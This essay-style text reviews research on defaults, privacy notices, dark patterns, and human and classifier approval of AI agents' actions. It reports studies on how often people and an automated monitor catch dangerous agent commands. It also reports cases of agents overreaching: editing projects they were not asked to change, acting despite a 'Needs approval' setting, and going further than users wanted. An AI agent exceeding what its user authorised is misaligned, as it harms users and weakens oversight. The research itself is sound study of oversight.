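Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, designed an experiment to distinguish between explanations for the effect of defaults. Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, offered its employees a savings account for six months. An open lottery set each of 949 employees' default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and Roshan's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved. Employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving two months later than those with the 0% default.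 The 50% match had about the same effect as the default.

Endorsement can't easily explain this, because the employees knew that a lottery had set their default. If they had thought Roshan was recommending 5%, some of those who started at 0% should have moved to 5%. Only 1.3% did, and most people who opted in chose the maximum of 10%.

Making the change also took little effort. Employees could call, email or text the human resources department, and most of them knew this. They had not simply forgotten about the account, either. When Blumenstock and colleagues texted some of them their current rate and the number to call, fewer than 3% changed anything.

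Offering a phone consultation about the account did help, and 11.5% of those offered one changed their rate. Of the 54 people who switched, 47 had asked for help calculating how much they would end up with at different rates. They had chosen to ask, so they may already have been keener to switch. Still, the result suggests that working out which rate to choose was a bigger obstacle than making the change. Procrastination seems to have made this worse, since employees who put more weight on immediate rewards in a separate test with real money were more likely to stay with the default.

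The reference-point explanation is harder to dismiss. If employees had used their old take-home pay as their reference point, those who started at 5% with no match should have gone back to 0%, yet 36% of them were still contributing 5% at the end. But the split between pay and savings that the lottery assigned them may have become their new reference point, and Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule this out.

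At the end of the six months, Roshan stopped matching contributions and asked all employees to choose whether to save from then on. Of the 161 employees who had started at 0% with no match, only one had opted in during the first two pay periods. When they had to choose, about a third of this group decided to save. Some of those who did may have changed their minds, but few can have firmly decided against saving at the start.

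The default had also changed what people wanted. Among employees with no match, half of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with a third of those who had started at 0%. The 5% group may have learned that they could afford to save, or may just have got used to saving. This makes it harder to treat a later active choice as a neutral test of whether the original default was right.

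### How large and how reliable the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default increased the share of people who took it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, including those that measured amounts of money, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a change that is so easy to make.

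The results varied widely, however. Forty-six showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two people were less likely to choose the default. Chance accounted for only about 2% of this variation, so the average is a poor guide to what a new default will do. Effects tended to be larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They also tended to be larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like what people already had. Endorsement may therefore matter in many settings, even though the Afghan experiment produced a large effect without it.

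Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the average effect across published studies can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution because these checks are unreliable when results vary so much between studies.

The wider research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, gives more cause for concern. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In a reply the same year, Maier and colleagues adjusted for publication bias and got 0.04, which is close to zero. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this bias by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. The nudges in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average,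 compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

These criticisms apply less to defaults than to nudges in general. Most of the nudge units' trials changed a letter or an email, which people can ignore, whereas a default takes effect even if people ignore it. The Afghan lottery and the large replication on organ donation also found clear effects, and publication bias is unlikely to have produced both. But the replication suggests that the early estimates were too high.

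White and colleagues think that much of the variation in default effects comes from how long people have to decide. In four experiments they asked people whether they would donate to a charity or a service organisation, and in some of them gave people only two seconds to answer. Defaults had a strong effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones, even when people didn't know their time was limited. This might explain why defaults have sometimes failed or backfired in medicine. For example, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when it was the default, and 75% when it wasn't.

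Employees have months to think about a pension and mostly keep the default anyway, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. But an employee can put the decision off for a year without giving it five minutes' thought, whereas a parent who must answer a question about a vaccine will probably think about it.

### From pensions to an assistant's settings

Ana's first evening with the assistant resembles the cases in which defaults had the strongest effects, because she is in a hurry and can't easily tell which option suits her. If the company turns training on by default, many more users will probably have it on than if they had to opt in. The experiments vary too much for us to tell whether the difference would be 10 percentage points or 50, and a confusing sentence on the settings page might matter more than the default.

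Fewer people might stay with a protective default than these results suggest. As Willis points out in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, such a default relies on people with weak or conflicted preferences keeping it, and the experimenters, unlike some companies, had no reason to talk them out of it.

A recorded choice leads more directly to the outcome in AI training than in organ donation. Once the setting is on, the company can use Ana's chats without waiting for a rare event or asking her family. The weak evidence that presumed consent increases transplants is therefore no reason to think that a training default would be harmless.

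Turning on training by default can have lasting effects even on people who later opt out. If Ana turns it off after six months, the company may already have trained a model on her chats. If training is off by default, she can turn it on later and lose very little, much as an employee who joins a pension late can save more to make up for it.

Few of these experiments tried to measure whether the default benefited people. Blumenstock and colleagues did, and found that employees who started at 5% felt somewhat more financially secure, but were no happier overall, and their families were no less likely to go without food. A company could similarly test whether memory helps its users by turning it on for a random half of them, then comparing how often people in each group had to repeat themselves and how often the assistant brought up something they would rather it had forgotten.

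## Experiments on privacy notices and consent pop-ups

A default takes effect when people do nothing, but informed consent to training requires them to open the notice, read it, understand it and choose the option that suits them. Researchers have studied each step, mostly on websites and ordinary software, and found that some people don't complete it.

### Opening the notice

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

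It might not matter that few people read privacy notices if those few protected everyone else. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough buyers compare terms, and a seller can't tell them from the rest, it has to offer everyone good terms to keep the ones who compare. In one of their examples, this works when a third of buyers are informed.

In a 2009 version of their paper, Bakos and colleagues checked whether 0.2% of customers reading the terms could be enough to make a seller improve them. They estimated the cost to a seller of offering one better term, maintenance and support, and found that losing every customer who reads the terms would cost the seller less. This would probably hold with ten times as many readers, and perhaps with a hundred times as many.

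The few people who looked at the agreements seem to have done so where it was most useful, opening more of those from small companies and for free programs, which are riskier. Many of the others may have been relying on a well-known company's reputation, and Bakos and colleagues accept that reputation might restrain sellers even when nobody reads the agreements. But reputation is a weaker restraint on what outsiders can't observe, such as who inside an AI company can open a stored chat.

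Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it, and that those who did read it were equally likely to buy regardless of its terms. Even an offer of money can go unnoticed. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem*, describe how the software company PC Pitstop promised a possible payment in its licence to people who read that far and got in touch, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

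### Reading it

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated in 2008 how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website she visited, once a year. A typical policy on the most popular sites had 2,514 words, and people with a high-school education read about 250 words a minute. Traffic figures suggested that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. So:

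2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy

10 minutes × 1,462 sites ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading privacy policies in full would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy just to find the company's street address would still take about 25 minutes a day, or 154 hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor also valued the time it would take to read privacy policies at $3,534 per person, or $781 billion for the whole United States. American online advertising was then worth about $21 billion. The dollar estimate is less certain than the estimate of hours, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from sites that people visit at work, where McDonald and Cranor value an hour at twice the average wage.

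The hours are also questionable because they include many sites where little is at stake. Someone who worries only about credit-card theft can skip the policies of sites that don't take cards, but someone who wants to compare rival sites before choosing one might need twice as long. Also, most people didn't have smartphones in 2008. According to an article on Carnegie Mellon University's website, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler later added up the privacy policies of the apps on his own phone and got nearly a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

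Most people spend only seconds reading privacy policies and terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by using a "quick join" button. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take about a quarter of an hour to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. These terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

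The students had some reason to be less careful. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, they believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they were helping to evaluate it before its launch. No court would enforce the clause about the child, so missing it would not have harmed them. The clause about employers is more worrying, because a real company might include and enforce such a term.

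### Understanding it

McDonald and Cranor gave each participant one of six privacy policies and five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on an email marketing list. The median time needed was 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy, and even a 928-word policy didn't take much less time.

People can also read a privacy policy carefully and still disagree about what it means. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg and colleagues (2015) asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary users the same nine questions about a set of policies. The groups agreed about some practices but interpreted others very differently, especially data sharing, and people within each group also disagreed. If experts can't agree on what a policy allows, it is hard to say what a user consented to by clicking "accept".

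Shorter and clearer privacy notices only help people who are willing to look at them. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested simpler notices in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* by showing people different versions before asking them intimate questions. Some saw a version that followed experts' advice on clear design, and others saw a short warning label. Neither made much difference to what people understood or how much they revealed.

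### Choosing

Many people respond to consent dialogs out of habit. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared about privacy more than most. Polite wording reduced the share who agreed, as did buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary. People agreed more often when the dialog looked like a licence agreement, which users normally have to accept before they can continue. More than half responded within eight seconds, too little time to read the text.

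Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had learned from years of consent pop-ups to click "accept" without thinking. If so, each unnecessary request makes the next one less informative, and users may learn the same habit from an AI agent that asks for permission dozens of times a day.

Researchers have studied these choices most in cookie banners. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use them to track people across sites. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* traces the banners to a 2002 EU directive that let people refuse cookies. The EU changed this from an opt-out to an opt-in in 2009, and banners spread widely after the GDPR took effect in 2018.

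*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner at the lower left of the screen than to one elsewhere. They accepted tracking more often when they could simply accept or decline than when they had to allow each category or company separately. About 10% of visitors on computers and 30% on phones accepted every tracking company when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the boxes started out empty.

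Neither result measures how many visitors wanted tracking. The total for ticked boxes includes people who pressed the button to get rid of the banner, while the total for empty boxes leaves out people who wouldn't have minded tracking but saw no reason to tick anything. A company could use the first result to argue that millions welcome personalised advertising, and a privacy campaigner could use the second to argue that almost nobody does.

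In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020), forty volunteers installed a browser extension that showed each of them consent pop-ups in eight common designs on the sites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference to consent.

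The sample was only forty people, so the exact figures could easily be off. But removing the reject button didn't make the volunteers like advertising more. Someone who accepts tracking only when refusing takes two more clicks may not care much either way. In that case, their consent is weak evidence of what they want, and it depends mostly on how the designer arranged the buttons.

Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent pop-ups, and found that most arranged the pop-ups in their own favour. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three of the study's conditions: they waited for a clear act of agreement, made refusing everything as easy as accepting it, and left optional boxes unticked by default.

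### Dark patterns

Designers call an interface a dark pattern if it steers people into choices against their own interests, for example by hiding the refusal button or asking a confusing question. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well such designs work. They told almost 2,000 American adults that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan, which would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee, and let them decline.

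- With a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11% kept the plan.
- With mild dark patterns, such as an "Accept and continue (recommended)" button next to one marked "Other options", 26% kept it.
- With aggressive ones, which made people sit through several timed screens of information before they could refuse, 42% kept it.

Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made little difference. The number of screens people had to get through to decline seems to have influenced them more.

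The aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but the mild ones caused little resentment and still more than doubled acceptance. A company that worries about its reputation therefore has reason to prefer mild ones. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild patterns. In a second, larger experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were among the most effective tactics.

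Participants didn't pay for the plan, and some might have looked more carefully at a real bill. Still, the results help explain how a protective default can become "slippery," as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call it, since the company designs the screen that invites people to opt out of the default.

### Why better notices are not enough

Solove argued in 2013 that the notice-and-consent model, which he calls "privacy self-management", cannot scale. Even a well-informed and perfectly rational person deals with too many organisations to manage her privacy with each one separately, and many of the companies that hold her data never deal with her.

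Even if every website replaced its policy with an honest summary that took one minute to read, reading the 1,462 summaries implied by McDonald and Cranor's figures would take more than 24 hours a year. That excludes apps, changes to old policies and the time needed to act on what the summaries say. Simplification makes each decision easier, but companies can add new decisions faster than anyone can simplify the old ones.

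Consent often fails to give people real control, but if regulators decide which uses of data to allow, they will forbid some that particular people would have been happy with. Solove calls this the consent dilemma and doesn't conclude that the law should abolish consent.

Consent also has a value that none of the experiments measure. Asking Ana before using her letters to her landlord acknowledges that she has a say, and lets her refuse for reasons the company might find silly. The evidence about how people read notices doesn't refute this argument from dignity, since a person can object to tracking on principle without knowing how a cookie works. But the argument fails when a pop-up has no reject button.

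The shoppers who look at a software company's terms, one in a thousand, are too few to make the company improve them, but the notice may still be very useful to those shoppers. A journalist protecting a source, or a woman hiding from a violent former partner, may have good reason to spend an hour on a policy that everybody else should ignore. Such readers need accurate information and settings that work, however few people use them.

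Notices can also protect people who never open them, because journalists, researchers and regulators read them on everyone's behalf. McDonald and Cranor note that American companies were generally free not to publish a privacy policy, but once they had published one, the Federal Trade Commission could take action against them for breaking it. A single careful reader can help millions of users. I think this is the best reason to require detailed notices, but it doesn't justify showing them to every user who wants to get on with something else.

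An ineffective notice can shift blame from the company to the user without making the user any safer. Most people don't read fine print, but courts still generally enforce it. Experiments in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) suggest that ordinary people take a similar view: they regard agreement to fine print as less meaningful than agreement to negotiated terms, but still blame consumers who suffer because of something they didn't read.

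### The legal response

European lawmakers have responded partly by raising the standard for consent. Besides setting four conditions for valid consent, the GDPR requires companies to keep consent requests clearly separate from other matters and write them in plain language.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the ban on pre-ticked boxes in 2019, in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. People who wanted to enter saw a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. The court ruled that leaving it ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether a person had agreed or had failed to notice the box. It also ruled that websites must say how long cookies last and whether other companies can use them. California similarly does not count agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns as consent.

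These rules improve the choice for people who make one, but the GDPR's duty of data protection by default does more for people who don't. Article 25 requires companies to use, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. But the company defines the purpose, which gives it considerable influence over what counts as necessary. For example, keeping Ana's chats for a year isn't necessary for answering her question about a letter, but it may be necessary for "improving our models".

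Another approach is to let people set their privacy preferences once. Browser makers tried this in the early 2000s with P3P, a format that let a browser compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences, but most users never heard of it. A later signal, Do Not Track, failed because most websites ignored it and no law made them comply. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California and some other American states as a request not to sell the user's data or share it for targeted advertising. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a Californian case that included a charge of ignoring the signal. From January 2027, a Californian law will require browsers to offer such a signal. It saves users a lot of attention, but it wouldn't stop the company behind Ana's assistant from training its own models on her chats.

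The EU may not follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. It would have required websites to respect an automatic signal from the browser, and large browser makers to provide one. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that drops both duties. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council would instead:

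- require websites to offer refusal in one click;
- stop them from asking again for at least four months after a refusal, where the Commission had proposed six;
- remove the need for consent for some low-risk purposes, such as a site's own anonymous visitor statistics.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France opposed the browser signal because they feared for the European economy. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, had urged governments not to reject it merely because most consumers would probably choose not to be tracked. Both sides seem to expect that people would refuse far more often if they had to answer only once. A drawback of the signal is that consent under the GDPR must be specific, while a single browser setting covers many different companies. BEUC accepts this and wants signals that let people make separate choices.

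The Council's position, by contrast, would move AI training further from consent. A company could use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned but not to ask their permission first. Many companies already rely on this ground, though KIberblick notes that its use for AI training has been legally disputed. The new rule would settle that dispute in the companies' favour and guarantee people a right to object.

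None of this is law yet. As of December 2026, the European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments from Parliament's members on the privacy parts alone. If the Council's version survives, Ana will find it easier to refuse cookies, but a company will be able to train on her chats until she finds out and objects.

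## Experiments on approving an AI agent's actions

When an AI agent asks for permission to act, its user can't settle on one answer and give it every time, as she could in principle with cookie banners, which are much alike. The agent chooses its actions while it works, so she has to judge the consequences of each one as it comes up, in the middle of a task she handed over to save time.

Ana can easily check a request to buy a train ticket, but programmers often have to judge a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine even though the script could contain any instructions. Of the 290 user reports the paper analyses, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. *When a Permitted Action Completes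 a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that are harmful only because of what came before. For example, it may be fine for an agent to read Ana's bank statement and then email her landlord, unless the email contains the statement.

People tend to review each approval request less carefully as the number of requests grows. This is called approval fatigue, and it can leave a user with a long record of approvals she hardly thought about.

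### One dangerous command

Anthropic has tested how carefully people review the actions of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

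The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. So the testers would have been almost useless as a backup. They might have done better if they had seen only the few commands the classifier was unsure about.

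Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but testers who click quickly also see more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue during the session can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, as people seem to do with consent dialogs. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

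That last possibility is a serious weakness, because the testers had nothing at risk. A programmer who could lose their own customer database might look harder. Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that this one still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

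A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. These cases were probably harder to judge than the commands in the experiment, because the agent's actions looked like reasonable steps in helping the user.

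In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

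Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects with real stakes. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

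### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API as irreversible. The experiment with the planted prompt is much better evidence of inattention, because the right answer to that prompt was "no".

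Skipping the prompts may even be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and checking a command takes ten seconds. A programmer would have to spend nearly three hours checking to stop one dangerous command. That is well worth the time if the command would delete a company's records but not if it would spoil a scratch file, and she can't tell which it would do without looking at it.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they are shown. Plans arrive less often, and they concern what the user wants done, which she knows about. But people may reject a plan because they want something changed, without having noticed any danger. They can also defer heavily to the agent when they accept a plan. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that 50 data analysts went along with an agent's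 randomly assigned leaning on 86% of analytical decisions.

Many users have stopped answering approval prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

People who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still be supervising it in another way. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

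This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can also come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

### The new default

Anthropic used these results to justify changing the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. By December, current versions usually started in auto mode on every plan. Users can switch back to approving each action, and some actions, such as deleting certain critical folders, normally require approval in every mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

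On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The change affects many people who, like Ana, don't write software. The case for it is weaker because Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code. Ana is probably much better than a professional tester at judging whether an assistant should post about her holiday, though she may be worse at judging a line of code.

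Under auto mode, Ana no longer consents to each action. The classifier estimates from her messages what she has authorised and lets the agent proceed if the action seems acceptable. If she has never opened the menu, she hasn't clearly consented to this arrangement either. Anthropic can reply that the testers' clicks were hardly meaningful consent. The best argument for the default is therefore that it prevents more harm than asking does, but this argument would fail for any group of users who review actions well.

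In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to rely on automated decisions that users could barely see or control.

Sometimes the settings were misleading. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking, for instance by creating a draft email. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval every time, but its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, opened Gmail without offering any permission settings. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can make users think they have more control than they do. A user who believes that an agent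 will always ask first has little reason to watch it. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

### Rules set in advance

An alternative is to let users decide once, in plain language, what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, actions that went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

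Yan compared three designs:

- Some participants approved or refused every action.
- Others had an AI model that let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to them.
- The remaining participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

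| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review, after adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them. The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

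Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the automated review in this experiment never blocked anything itself, and it referred all seven overreach actions to the participant. It removed almost half of the prompts, all for harmless actions, but participants were no stricter about the remaining ones, at least in a session this short.

The rules had little effect because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

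"Ask" is an understandable choice when one rule covers very different actions. Ana may want her assistant to pay for a taxi that she requested but not for travel insurance that she didn't. A "never" rule would stop both payments, and such rules did block eleven actions that the tasks required. But the variety of actions under one rule explains only part of the result, because 23 of the 35 people who set rules also chose "ask" for reading private information, where every attempt in the simulated day was overreach. They couldn't know what requests were coming, so deciding later probably seemed safe.

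It is harder to explain why people who had set rules then approved more of what they were asked about. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the people who did see them may have been more willing to agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions that rules settled automatically, 60% of all overreach went ahead in the standing-rules group, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action. People with standing rules don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, while people asked about everything spent about eight. However, the latter also saw more trivial requests. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

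Chance may also have played a part, because the standing-rules group had only 35 people. Yan recruited 19 of them later, without random assignment, to bring the group closer in size to the others. The 16 who were randomly assigned blocked even less overreach relative to the other groups, but 16 is a very small sample.

Overreach also isn't always harmful. Yan counted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, but most people in every group approved it, and many may have been glad of it. Other approvals are more troubling. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would want an assistant to do certain things. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the matching action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or not bothered to object. Participants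 reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor measure of what an interface protects them from.

### Why the results differ so much

People who were asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment refused 60% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94% of those that the tasks required, so they could evidently tell the two apart fairly well. Professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, although one would expect people to refuse such commands more often than an optional lounge pass.

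Session length explains part of the gap. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions and finished the study in about eleven minutes, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts. But even early in their sessions the testers refused only about 17%, so most of the gap must come from something else.

Wording probably mattered more. Yan's prompts described actions in ordinary language, such as "Read your private messages", and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Anyone can understand that, whereas even an expert may need time to work out a command. Bad requests were also much more common in Yan's experiment, where seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine ones.

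The two groups also had different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new assistant, so reviewing requests was their main job. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, so a prompt interrupted their coding.

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. When Ana uses an assistant at home, her prompts might be as readable as Yan's, but she would see them for months, most would be harmless, and she would want to get on with her evening. She might therefore do much worse than Yan's participants.

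### What programmers say about their approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle an AI agent's permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, and another described shipping code without reading it because it was due in three hours.

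These answers probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers from their own contacts and online communities, and people can't report what they failed to notice.

The survey is more useful for learning what people try to look out for. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. Checking selectively makes good use of limited attention, but it works only if users can tell from the prompt that a request is risky. They could easily approve a risky script with a dull name. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user could undo an action.

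These experiments also give reason not to treat repeated approval as evidence of what someone wants. A programmer who has approved the same kind of command forty times may trust the agent, but may also be tired or in a hurry. A system that learns a user's permissions from her past decisions could therefore turn a habit of approving without reading into a lasting rule. Another reason for caution is that some of Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never want.

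An agent may do more than the user approved, even when the user approved carefully. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit but hadn't been asked to. Refusals can be just as unclear. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any method that requires her password, and a "Deny" button doesn't let her say which.

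## Experiments on persuasion by AI assistants

When Ana sees a permission prompt, she at least knows she has something to decide. When she asks an assistant which phone to buy, or lets it finish her sentence about the death penalty, its words may change her mind without any prompt. If she doesn't notice this influence, she can't refuse it, and it is hard to see how she could have agreed to it.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

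An assistant informs Ana if it gives her relevant facts without steering her towards a conclusion. It persuades her if it argues for a conclusion and she can tell. It manipulates her if it steers her towards a conclusion while hiding that purpose or misleading her about the facts she would use to judge that conclusion. The purpose may be the company's or that of an advertiser paying it. This account follows Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), who hold in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose.

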